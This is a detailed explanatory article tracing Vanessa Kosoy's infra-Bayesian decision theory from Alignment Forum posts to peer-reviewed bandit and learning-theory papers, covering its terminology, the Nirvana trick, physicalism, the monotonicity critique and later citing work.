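In April 2022, Kosoy told Filan in her second AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that she posted more or less all of her work on the Alignment Forum. She was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley. She had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and researched AI alignment for about seven. The peer-reviewed papers came later, from her work for two university degrees.

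### From a master's thesis to three papers

Kosoy wrote her master's thesis at the Hebrew University under Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a machine-learning theorist. In the journal article based on the thesis, she thanks him in particular for emphasizing the need for examples. The article has eight, including the traffic lights and the patient with three symptoms. She submitted it in November 2024 and revised it in April 2025, and it appeared that July.

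By then Kosoy had moved to the Technion in Haifa. On her forum profile, she says she is a PhD student in Shay Moran's group there and her PhD research and alignment research are "one and the same". Moran is first author on *List Online Classification*, one of the papers most closely related to the COLT 2026 paper.

Kosoy also leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which is Appel's affiliation on the COLT 2025 paper. She directs AI research at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an organization in Rehovot that the journal article lists along with the Technion.

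MIRI and Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity from the effective altruism movement, supported both the journal article and the COLT 2025 paper. Kosoy also had a Hebrew University scholarship for outstanding students for the article. For the COLT paper, Appel and Kosoy also had support from the Survival and Flourishing Corporation and the British government's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA). So organizations concerned about advanced AI continued to fund the work, although that concern does not appear in either paper's introduction.

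Kosoy announced the thesis in May 2024 in *linear infra bayesian bandits* and gave two reasons why it matters. First, it complements the earlier regret bound of Tian and colleagues. Her games, unlike theirs, have no states, but she describes hypotheses by a list of parameters, so her bound grows with the number of parameters, as learning theorists usually expect. Second, she found features with no counterpart in the classical theory, such as the quantities R and S and the advantage of equations over inequalities.

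Her reasons do not include reaching an academic audience, but a commenter under *linear infra bayesian bandits* argued for doing so. The commenter thought that much good AI safety work isn't prestigious enough by academic standards to engage the academics who could contribute to it, and that work by authors who avoid peer review is often worse because they miss its feedback.

### The same ideas under other names

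The thesis is titled *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* at the university and "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" on the forum. The forum announcement of the COLT 2025 paper, *New Paper* (2025), calls it "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" and gives *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* as the "official title". It also puts "infra-Bayesian" in brackets after "robust", as a translation for forum readers.

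The word "infra-Bayesian" doesn't appear in the abstract or introduction of either paper. The journal article's keywords are multi-armed bandits, game theory, regret bounds, upper confidence bound and imprecise probability. Its 15 references include Kosoy's thesis but no forum posts, and none of the COLT 2025 paper's 27 references is a forum post.

The table shows how the main terms in the posts and papers correspond. In the posts, a "crisp" infradistribution is one that is just a credal set, and "Murphy" is whatever picks the worst case.

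| Forum posts | Journal article | COLT 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| infra-Bayesian | imprecise | robust, multivalued |
| crisp infradistribution | credal set | imprecise belief |
| infra-Bayesian law, belief function | hypothesis | model |
| Murphy | adversary, nature | nature |
| worst-case expected value | lower prevision | worst-case expectation |
| infra-MDP | no equivalent | robust Markov decision process |
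| a-measure, general infradistribution | no equivalent | no equivalent |
| Nirvana | no equivalent | no equivalent |

The COLT 2026 paper adds yet another adjective, "ambiguous", for hypotheses that only list the possible labels.

Kosoy gives a technical reason for at least one of these changes in a footnote to *linear infra bayesian bandits*. She explains that her thesis says "imprecise" because its regret bound holds for the worst hypothesis in the class, so the method is not "Bayesian" in any non-trivial sense. IUCB has no prior over its hypotheses, unlike the full infra-Bayesian agent. The explanation fits the COLT 2025 paper less well, because its forecaster starts with a distribution of wealth over hypotheses, which Appel and Kosoy call a prior. But even there the agent chooses its actions to guard against the worst hypothesis, not the average one.

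Some ideas from the posts appear in the papers without their names. Diffractor and Vanessa argued in 2020 that a hypothesis should be what they called a belief function, which assigns each policy a set of distributions over everything that might happen. They preferred this to a set of environments because two different sets of environments can give every policy the same possible results. In the reinforcement learning part of the COLT 2025 paper, a hypothesis assigns each policy a set of distributions over whole episodes, so it is a belief function restricted to credal sets.

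The argument against realizability also remained, but its emphasis changed. In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose environment is the entire world, including the AGI itself. The COLT 2025 paper applies it to "agents operating in the physical world", with examples including a self-driving car and a system that manages an investment portfolio.

The forum announcement and the paper also present the COLT 2025 forecaster differently. The announcement, *New Paper*, describes the close connection between infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant induction as remarkable. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed Garrabrant induction to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a simulated market where traders bet on the statements. The paper's introduction cites Garrabrant's work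 only as one of three inspirations for its prediction market.

Kosoy similarly changed the setting of her result about conditional probabilities. Her regret bound works well for hypotheses that fix the probability of one event given another. On the forum, she relates these hypotheses to "model splinters", alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong's idea about what happens when an agent's concepts stop fitting the world. The journal article instead uses them to describe how likely a patient is to have one symptom given the others.

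### General infradistributions and the update rule

None of the three peer-reviewed papers uses a-measures. Kosoy wrote in *linear infra bayesian bandits* that extending the thesis beyond credal sets is a natural open question, but that she left it out because motivating it would need too much additional context.

She also suspects that the extension would be useful, because her regret bound becomes very weak when S is near 0. Her alternative uses measures whose total may be less than 1. One can restrict the solutions of a hypothesis's equations to probability distributions and then add all the smaller measures beneath them, or add the smaller measures first and then restrict. The two orders give different results, and she expects that the second would make S unnecessary. If she is right, mathematics left out of the papers would improve a theorem in them.

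The papers leave out the update rule for a different reason, which is that their agents don't need it. In a bandit problem, each action is complete before the next round starts. In the COLT 2025 paper's reinforcement learning problem, the agent fixes its policy for the whole episode in advance. This is the way around the problem that Kosoy had acknowledged in 2021. The algorithms learn between rounds by other methods.

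Kosoy told Filan that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described a rule equivalent to this one in terms of orderings of policies. She and Appel added the description in terms of a-measures and the matching one in terms of functions.

### The Nirvana trick

The papers also leave out the device that lets infra-Bayesian agents deal with predictors. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

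The infra-Bayesian agent considers one environment for each possible prediction. In the table, "Nirvana" is the enormous or infinite reward that the trick gives an agent for acting against the prediction:

| Policy | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
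| One box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, with Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Without Nirvana, the agent takes both boxes, because it has to allow for a wrong prediction. With Nirvana, it takes one box.

Diffractor and Vanessa warn that this simple version doesn't quite work, partly because a prediction can concern a situation that never occurs. Suppose the large box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, it leaves the large one empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it can't act against the prediction and reach Nirvana. The environment with the wrong prediction can therefore still be the worst case.

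They give two ways to repair the Nirvana trick. Treating Nirvana as an infinite reward lets them represent any problem in which the environment depends on the agent's policy, but it makes the mathematics ugly. Treating it as a reward of 1 in every later round makes the mathematics more elegant and closer to learning theory, but it covers fewer problems. The transparent box problem shows this limitation, because a finite reward multiplied by a probability of zero adds nothing.

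Another drawback of the infinite version is that it fails if the agent randomizes. An agent that tossed a coin to decide how many boxes to take would have an even chance of contradicting either prediction. Its expected reward would be infinite in both environments, so comparing worst cases would no longer help it choose.

Diffractor and Vanessa therefore use only deterministic policies. They also argue that an agent shouldn't assume it has a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can read. To randomize, it can enter a string of bits into the environment's random number generator, which may be biased, insecure or missing.

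The infinite version would not fit into the COLT 2025 paper, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. However, the paper's framework can express a repeated Newcomb's problem without any trick. If the agent commits to a policy at the start of each round and the predictor is always right, "take one box" is an arm that pays $1 million and "take both" is an arm that pays $1,000. An ordinary bandit algorithm would therefore learn to take one box.

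But this treats the policy as a single action. The posts are about an agent that decides as events unfold, updates on what it sees, and still acts as it would have planned at the start. Diffractor and Vanessa's version of such an agent needs both the update rule and the Nirvana trick. In a later review of the 2020 introduction, one of its authors wrote that the trick no longer looks like a "weird hack", because it follows directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

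### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel extended the theory in November 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism, which removes the boundary between an agent and its environment. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a hypothesis predicts what the agent will observe. The laws of physics alone don't do this, because they describe particles and fields, not the picture on a robot's camera. The agent also needs "bridge rules" to translate the physical description into observations, and these are very complicated.

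Kosoy gave Filan an example of what can go wrong when someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel turns black. The AI considers the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss this at once, since nothing in nature singles out one camera. But for an agent that describes the world through its own pixels, "all pixels are black" is a very simple condition. The strange hypothesis is only slightly more complex than the normal one, so the agent takes it seriously.

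A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the universe from the outside. It is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of all computer programs. The agent knows its own source code, so it can ask where in this universe the code is running and what inputs it receives there. The agent should expect to see those inputs.

In this theory, whether a universe runs a program depends on how different the universe would look if the program gave a different output. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines its own program receiving a red room as input and responding by raising the left hand, then by raising the right hand instead. If the physical universe looks different in the two cases, the program is running with that input and the hypothesis predicts a red room, whereas if the universe looks the same, the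 program isn't running with that input. If the two cases partly overlap, the overlap determines the probability that it is running. The "bridge transform" is the operation that works this out for all programs.

One consequence is that the number of copies of an agent doesn't matter. Kosoy argued that the number isn't even well defined, because an agent running on a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors might count as one copy or two. She also had preliminary work on an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every measurable quantity has a value and follows the usual probabilities when considered alone, but there is complete Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated.

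Physicalism's hypotheses are sets of measures that may add up to less than 1, and the papers leave out the mathematics this requires. In 2022, Kosoy still wanted to prove regret bounds for physicalist agents. The follow-up work has appeared on the forum. *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, lists a February 2024 post on quantum mechanics and Marcus Ogren's "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" from April 2025. Ogren also read drafts of Kosoy's journal article.

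### How much of the theory the papers test

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy listed three contributions of the original posts. They put the update rule into a new mathematical language, combined imprecise probability with concepts from reinforcement learning such as regret bounds, and showed that in problems like Newcomb's, infra-Bayesianism leads to roughly the same behaviour as functional decision theory. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The peer-reviewed papers continue only the work on learning.

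That part of the theory could have failed. In Kosoy's own example with inequalities, regret grows almost as fast as it would for an agent that never learns. Every credal set corresponds to an infradistribution, so if agents could not learn hypotheses made of credal sets at a reasonable rate, they could not learn the more general hypotheses made of infradistributions either. The bounds in the journal article and the COLT 2025 paper show that agents can learn several large classes of hypotheses at a reasonable rate, which is good evidence that a learning theory of this kind is possible.

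A regret bound for credal sets gives no guarantee for the general theory's hypotheses with offsets, and it doesn't show whether the bridge transform correctly identifies which programs a universe runs. A referee could accept every theorem in the three papers and still think physicalism is mistaken.

The regret bounds in the papers are new, and they belong to what Kosoy considers a main contribution, though credal sets, maximin choice and robust Markov decision processes are all older than the posts. The papers don't test the ideas that most clearly set the posts apart from earlier work on imprecise probability. These are that an agent can use the theory to handle predictors as events unfold, and to find itself in a world it describes from the outside.

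### The forum after the first papers

Forum posts on the theory continued after it appeared in journals and proceedings. According to *Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb published five between May and December 2025, four of them with separate proof sections. She begins with how Bayesianism is inadequate for AI alignment and then introduces reinforcement learning. The next posts cover credal sets and learnability, and "crisp" decision processes.

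In the review of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, one of the two announced a "living textbook" that would explain the theory from scratch. They now send newcomers to Gelb's series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses largely the same mathematics as the peer-reviewed papers. Newcomers still have to read the old sequence to learn about general infradistributions.

Gelb's post of December 2025 takes up a subject that the papers leave out. Its title is "Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism".

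## How forum readers and referees checked the work

Forum readers check a post after it appears, and only if they want to. *Infra-Bayesianism*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, shows how many comments each post received. By May 2026, the 2020 introduction had 62 comments and two reviews. *Basic Inframeasure Theory* had 20 comments, *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* had seven, and *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which takes an hour to read by the site's estimate, had one. None of the eleven proof sections in the index (five from 2020, two on physicalism from 2021 and four by Gelb from 2025) had any comments.

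Some people may have checked the proofs in private. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy thanked Alex Mennen for feedback that made their drafts much easier to understand, and they invited readers to go through the posts together on a Discord server. But few people could check much of the work. David Matolcsi, who had spent several months studying the theory, reported in early 2023 that by Kosoy's count only three people fully understood the 2020 sequence. One of its two authors had also written exercises that let a reader rebuild much of the theory, but got little feedback because readers had to work through them all first.

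LessWrong holds a yearly review to find older posts that are still valuable. One of the introduction's authors reviewed it and endorsed it again. A reader called the sequence a favourite among the year's work on the theory of agents, but admitted to not understanding it.

### Questions about the worst case

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized new work in the field for the Alignment Newsletter, also needed help with the sequence. He wrote that he understood it well enough to summarize only after the AXRP interview of March 2021, more than six months after the first post.

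Shah posted his draft summary under the introduction, and the authors corrected it on two points. He had presented the theory as a response to the problem of an agent being part of its environment. They pointed out that an agent outside its environment has the same difficulty if the environment is too complex for it to compute. He had also credited them with showing how to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty. They replied that others had done this before, and that their contribution was to combine it with reinforcement learning. A referee would normally have to make this second correction, but here the authors made it themselves.

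Shah also asked why the agent should assume the worst. As far as he could see, an agent that assumed the best could behave the same way in Newcomb's problem, if acting against the prediction brought an infinitely bad reward instead of Nirvana. The authors agreed, but they chose the worst case because it guarantees that if one of the agent's hypotheses is true and the agent can learn it, the agent eventually earns at least that hypothesis's maximin value. An optimistic agent has no such guarantee. They added that almost any guarantee one might want can be written as a worst case of this kind, but the theorem they cited was unpublished, so readers could not check it.

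A credal set represents the claim that the true distribution lies inside it. Shah also asked what fact about the world could determine a set of a-measures with various offsets. He said he agreed with the authors about the mathematics but was confused about what it meant philosophically. The authors answered that a credal set guarantees a certain minimum if the true distribution is inside the set and nothing if it is outside. A general infradistribution guarantees a minimum that varies with the true distribution, so one can think of it as a property that distributions have to different degrees.

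Other readers worried that the agent would be paranoid. One imagined a gambler at a slot machine who must also consider that a meteor might come through the ceiling. The authors replied that if the agent gives 5% of its prior to "anything might happen", every action has the same value under this hypothesis, so it doesn't influence the choice. The reader objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, would still be worth something before a meteor strike. The authors then agreed that the hypothesis could lead the agent to take a precaution that sacrifices little enough reward. For example, suppose a phone call home lowers the reward by 0.01 in the normal world and raises it by 0.5 under the meteor hypothesis. The agent makes the call, because 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 is more than 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. If the call lowered the normal reward by 0.1, the agent would keep gambling.

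A related objection was that such an agent might destroy resources to stop "Murphy", the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case, from using them against it. In reply, one of the authors considered an agent with two hypotheses. Under one, the world is normal. Under the other, things can go worse the more energy is available. The agent leaves the energy alone if

P(normal) × loss from burning energy > P(hostile) × gain from burning energy

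If a loss of 0.5 has a probability of 90% and a gain of 0.8 has a probability of 10%, the weighted loss is 0.45 and the weighted gain is 0.08, so the agent behaves normally. With the probabilities reversed, they are 0.05 and 0.72, and the agent starts burning. The theory therefore avoids the problem only if the prior gives little weight to hostile hypotheses. The same is true of a Bayesian agent.

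One commenter questioned the update rule by changing one payoff in the introduction's coin example, where the agent doesn't know whether it is in COPY or REVERSE HEADS. The commenter raised the payoff for saying "heads" after the coin lands heads in REVERSE HEADS from 0 to 0.1. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan, because its worst-case expected value is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for naming the side that came up. But after the coin lands heads, saying "heads" earns at least 0.1 in either environment, while saying "tails" may earn nothing. The commenter asked why the agent should stick to its plan.

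The authors answered that one could also ask why Bayes' rule should make later beliefs follow from earlier ones, since priors are subjective. They defended the plan because regret bounds evaluate an agent's performance relative to its prior, but accepted that an agent sometimes has reason to trust its later reasoning more. The commenter disagreed with them about whether the update rule should preserve the plan, but had found no mistake in the mathematics, since the rule does preserve it.

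### Matolcsi's review

Matolcsi learned the theory during a fellowship of three and a half months at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. He joined the group working on infra-Bayesianism because he had a background in pure mathematics. In February 2023, he published a long and mostly critical review. Forum users gave it 109 points, almost as many as the introduction's 111, according to *Infra-Bayesianism*. (They were less kind to "Against Infrabayesianism", a one-minute read from July 2025, which stands at minus 15.)

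His first objection applies to any theory of ideal agents. Kosoy studies ideal agents in the hope that real AI systems will approximate them. This kind of reasoning works in chess. Nobody can predict Garry Kasparov's moves by examining his neurons. But one can prove that a perfect player never falls for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate, and expect the same of Kasparov.

Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AI systems will be close enough to any ideal for a theory of ideal agents to help. He compares them to Napoleon, who had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but only very roughly maximized expected value. A better theory of expected-value maximizers would not have helped British generals predict his movements, or helped his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Matolcsi expects AI systems to be a similar but stranger jumble of heuristics.

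He also found surprisingly few results. He compared infra-Bayesian agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. He found hardly any desirable property that someone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. In hindsight this didn't surprise him, since the problems are hard and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years.

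Two of AIXI's weaknesses were outside the theory's scope. An agent with such a broad set of hypotheses learns extremely slowly, and it can discover traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm, only by trying them. Matolcsi thought infra-Bayesianism improved on the classical theory when the truth is not among the hypotheses, but he could not tell by how much. In a later discussion, he suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses would also have to be impossibly detailed for it to do well. He advised newcomers to try to build a theory of their own before spending months on this one.

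Kosoy replied to the complaint about results partly by saying that more were on the way. In the comments, she cited the regret bound of Tian and colleagues and her own forthcoming bandit paper as evidence that algorithms can learn natural classes of imprecise hypotheses. The journal article and the COLT 2025 paper have since provided new bounds, so this part of Matolcsi's review is out of date. His point about traps still holds. In a bandit problem the agent can always pull a different arm next time, and in the COLT 2025 paper every episode starts from the same state, so neither agent can do itself irreversible harm.

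He praised the theory's handling of Newcomb's problem, but a commenter disagreed. The commenter asked why wrong predictions couldn't just be crossed out by hand, if the Nirvana trick gives them an infinite reward only so that the agent will ignore them. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the mathematics do without the trick, because a hypothesis can give wrong predictions no probability, so that its probabilities add up to less than 1.

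Kosoy thought the test should be whether an agent can learn to do well. In some Newcomb-like games, a classical reinforcement learner never reaches the best reward, however often it plays. She stated that an infra-Bayesian agent provably does, as long as the game is what she calls pseudocausal. Roughly, this means the agent's reward must not depend on how it would react to something that can never happen. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem fails this condition if the predictor is perfect, and Kosoy was inclined to say that agents shouldn't be expected to solve it. An agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out has to drop that hypothesis to be able to learn.

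She then corrected herself in the same thread. A reader had pointed out that pseudocausality is the wrong condition for physicalist agents, and that such an agent would take one box in a repeated version of the transparent problem. This is the clearest case in these discussions of a reader finding an error in an author's claim.

### The monotonicity principle

Matolcsi's most serious objection concerned physicalism, in which the value of a universe depends on which programs it runs. Under the monotonicity principle, a physicalist agent cannot give any computation a negative value, so it acts as if nothing that happens could be bad. It would agree to create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. Kosoy agreed that this was a serious problem.

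In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same problem. His argument needs the moral assumption that harm grows more slowly than the number of identical copies of the victim. If a computer simulates a person's torture and runs every step twice to check for errors, this hardly seems twice as bad as running each step once. Kosoy shares the assumption, and physicalism depends on a strong form of it.

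An infra-Bayesian agent also assumes the worst about anything it knows nothing about. If it has no information about the inside of quarks, it must allow for vast numbers of tiny simulations there, including copies of the torture it is considering. One more copy then adds almost no harm. For example, if harm grows with the square root of the number of copies and there are already a trillion, another copy adds one two-millionth of the harm done by the first. The ice cream still counts in full, because hidden ice creams would be good, so the worst case contains none.

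Matolcsi blames the worst-case rule for this. He thinks a large universe may well contain many copies of both the torture and the ice cream. But he has no reason to expect more copies of the torture, so he would still refuse the deal.

Kosoy replied under the post that the principle follows only if one also assumes that, for all the agent knows, anything might be simulated somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because its hypotheses then behave well mathematically when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectured that this matters for learning, but did not know whether it was necessary. She also said that she wasn't proposing to build a powerful AI on these foundations now, and that other approaches might explain or avoid the principle.

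Her reply leaves the flaw in physicalism, although an infra-Bayesian agent whose hypotheses rule out hidden simulations can treat torture as bad. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy had also suggested that a physicalist agent might not create much suffering in practice, because in a finite universe suffering takes up room that the agent could use for happiness. He answered that such an agent would still put the Earth's population in labour camps if doing so let it launch its space probes slightly sooner and fill more of the universe with happy computations. He considered physicalism basically a failed framework, although he thought its questions were important.

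A commenter on Matolcsi's post described a different problem with pessimism. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20% on average, so scrambling answers that score less than that would raise the score. The commenter argued that an agent that expects every unknown disturbance to do harm will misjudge all situations that are already worse than chance, such as a minefield.

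Matolcsi had hoped someone would report within a year or two whether there was an alternative to physicalism without the monotonicity principle. Marcus Ogren's "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" of April 2025 appears from its title to offer one. More than a year later, *Infra-Bayesianism* listed it with 43 points and no comments.

### What changed on the way to publication

The journal took eight months to publish Kosoy's bandit article, and she submitted the revised version five months in. The article's web page has the abstract, the 75-page text and a citation, but no referees' reports. The COLT proceedings also omit reviews. Readers can therefore only infer what the referees contributed by comparing versions, and other people may have prompted the changes.

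Kosoy had posted the thesis as a preprint in May 2024, six months before she submitted the article. The published version adds the subtitle *Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game*. The two abstracts are almost identical, but the published one corrects the spelling of "analogous" and drops the final sentence, about lower bounds on regret for special cases.

The article also leaves out those lower bounds, so its readers cannot tell whether the quantities R and S in its regret bound reflect a real difficulty or just the method of proof. It also omits the version of the main theorem with explicit constants and the result that regret in some games grows only logarithmically. A referee may have asked for these cuts, or Kosoy may just as well have made them herself to shorten a long article.

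The emphasis on examples probably came from Shalev-Shwartz, her thesis supervisor, rather than a referee. Ogren also read the drafts and may have caught some mistakes before the referees saw them.

Kosoy had translated her work into the language of imprecise probability and game theory well before the journal received it, so the academic vocabulary didn't come from the referees either. The preprint's abstract already describes the problem in terms of credal sets, lower previsions and a zero-sum game, and never mentions infra-Bayesianism. The COLT 2025 paper likewise had its academic title when she and Appel announced it on the forum in April 2025.

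Even after peer review, the journal article and the COLT 2025 paper give different powers of D_W in Kosoy's earlier bandit bound. The discrepancy does not affect the COLT paper's own theorem, but it affects how large an improvement the paper can claim.

Referees of a theory paper judge whether its theorems are correct and new, and whether it properly credits earlier work. Hardly anyone on the forum did this publicly. The thesis announcement drew six comments, and the COLT 2025 paper's announcement drew four. Forum readers mostly asked whether one should want an agent that reasons this way, which referees of the published papers would have little reason to ask. The monotonicity argument, for example, requires an agent that cares about things it will never observe. In the journal article and the COLT 2025 paper, the reward depends only on what the agent does and sees, and the COLT 2026 paper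 has no reward.

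## Who cites the papers and who cites the posts

Referees read a paper before it appears. After that, anyone may check, extend or ignore it, and reference lists are the main public evidence of what they did. But a citation can mean that someone improved a theorem or only that they mentioned the paper for completeness.

Within the original group, Appel and Kosoy's COLT 2025 paper, Kosoy's COLT 2026 paper, and Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) all cite earlier work on infra-Bayesianism. Vinayak Pathak is a new author, but he works at CORAL, the laboratory where Kosoy leads research. Outside the group, Aryal and colleagues built a program from the theory. Two teams of learning theorists worked on problems close to the one in the COLT 2026 paper: Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), and Hanneke, Mansouri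 and colleagues in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026).

| Date | Citing work | In the original group? | What they cite | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Appel and Kosoy | yes | bandit thesis | improve its regret bound |
| 2026 | Kosoy, COLT 2026 | yes | bandit article, COLT 2025 paper | discusses them as related work |
| May 2026 | Aryal and colleagues | no | five forum posts | use definitions, the update rule and a theorem |
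| June 2026 | Pour and colleagues | no | nothing | solve a neighbouring problem |
| October 2026 | Kosoy and Pathak | yes | thesis, article, both COLT papers, agenda posts | find an efficient algorithm for a special case |
| November 2026 | Hanneke and colleagues | no | COLT 2026 paper | mention it in one clause |

These are examples, not a full count. Appel and Kosoy generalized the decision-estimation coefficient of Foster and his co-authors and improved a bound by Tian and colleagues, but neither group is among the outsiders in the table.

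### An efficient algorithm from the same laboratory

The thesis left open whether the regret bound for its bandit problem could depend less on the number of dimensions, which Appel and Kosoy later settled. It also left open whether any algorithm with low regret could run in a reasonable time, without IUCB's exhaustive searches.

Kosoy and Pathak show that an efficient algorithm exists for a special case. The arms and the possible outcomes must each form a ball, and the reward must be linear in both. Each hypothesis must consist of equations linear in both the arm and the expected outcome. The quantity S from the bandit article must also stay above a known minimum.

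Their algorithm stores an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) instead of a list of hypotheses. The ellipsoid contains the combinations of arm and average outcome that the agent so far has reason to think possible. The agent values each arm by the worst outcome the ellipsoid contains for it and plays the arm with the highest value. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, the agent tries that arm first. The ellipsoid starts tiny, and a worst case over few outcomes tends to look better than the real one, so the agent is optimistic, as in IUCB. When the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log T of them. The agent never learns about options the adversary never uses, but it doesn't need to.

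In the simplest version, the agent plays each arm for a block of n rounds before it checks the average. A block that leads to an enlargement may cost up to about n in regret, and any other block costs about √n. Over T rounds, the total is roughly

n · log n + (T/n) · √n

The best block length is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means blocks of 10,000 rounds and regret of about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

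The better version doesn't wait for the end of a block. After every pull, the agent computes a penalty for how badly the average outcome fits the ellipsoid, and it moves on when the penalty times the number of pulls reaches a fixed limit. A big surprise ends the block after a few pulls, while an arm that behaves as expected can stay in play for a long time. The same penalty enters the score by which the agent picks arms, with a weight λ, and the total regret is then about

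λ · log T + T/λ

With λ = 1,000 and a million rounds, regret falls to about 1,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is the √T rate in the earlier papers.

The agent still has to find the best arm, the one whose minimum value over outcomes is highest. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite this minimum as a maximum, which turns the search into a single maximization. A known algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves it to high accuracy in polynomial time.

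They also show that small changes to this special case make the problem hard. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a serious restriction because the possible probabilities for any finite list of outcomes, such as the eight combinations of symptoms in Kosoy's patient example, form a simplex. The problem is also hard if the arms form a polytope with many faces, or if the equations contain products of arm, outcome and hypothesis. Even an oracle that instantly gave the best arm for any hypothesis would not always make learning easy.

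Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then improved the bound to √T, starting from their notes.

They draw on the earlier papers for specific mathematics. The setting and the condition on S come from Kosoy's article, and the result that the problem reduces to an ordinary adversarial bandit when there are finitely many arms comes from the thesis. They also cite forum posts as motivation. Neither Kosoy's article nor her COLT 2025 paper with Appel cites any forum posts. Two of the posts they cite belong to Kosoy's research agenda, and a third, by David Dalrymple, gives examples where a single probability isn't enough. They do not cite the 2020 sequence.

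Kosoy and Pathak are also much more open in the introduction about why the group does this work. They begin with the danger that a superintelligence might pursue goals that conflict with people's, which the introductions of the two earlier papers don't discuss. They cite Kosoy's own agenda for the claim that alignment needs efficient learners that work without realizability.

### Learning theorists with a neighbouring problem

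Pour and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute, study questions that have several correct answers. They have language models in mind, since a prompt usually has many acceptable completions. Their learner has to give one of the correct answers. In one version of the problem, it is then shown a single correct answer but isn't told whether its own was correct. Kosoy's learner gets the same feedback, but it has to predict a set that contains only correct answers. She had suggested predicting a single answer as an easier problem.

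A learner that needs just one right answer has a much easier task than the learner in Kosoy's game. In Kosoy's class of special instances, the label 1 is always permitted, so this learner can predict 1 every time and never make a mistake. In Kosoy's game, the same class leads to about √N mistakes. Pour and colleagues prove that a learner needing one right answer can guarantee no mistakes exactly when, on every instance, all the hypotheses in the class have some label in common. They also prove that, for a finite class, it can always keep its mistakes to at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses. For 1,000 hypotheses that is nine mistakes, compared with 999 in Kosoy's worst case.

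Kosoy's optimal algorithm keeps a tally of mistakes for each hypothesis, and Pour and colleagues define a "mistake offset function" that does the same job. Kosoy's preprint had been public for eight months when their first version appeared in February 2026, but neither that version nor the June 2026 version cites it. Pour and colleagues may well have reinvented the device independently, since it is a natural response to this kind of feedback.

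By November, two of them, Pour and Mansouri, had come across Kosoy's paper. Their paper with Steve Hanneke moves the problem from an adversary's sequence to randomly drawn examples. Its survey of related work mentions Kosoy in one clause, as studying a model where a prediction may consist of several labels. None of the paper's main theorems depends on Kosoy's.

In the same paragraph, they credit an argument from Pour and colleagues and adapt it to prove that some noisy problems are impossible to learn. Their example has one question, three labels and three hypotheses, which permit {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Two thirds of the time, the right answers are one particular pair, and otherwise only the remaining label is right. If a demonstrator picks evenly from the pair, the learner sees each label a third of the time, whichever pair it is. The best hypothesis is wrong one third of the time. A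 learner that can't tell which pair it is will be wrong 4/9 of the time on average, and more data doesn't help, so its error rate stays 1/9 above that of the best hypothesis. Kosoy's paper excludes similar noise by assuming that users never choose a forbidden emoji.

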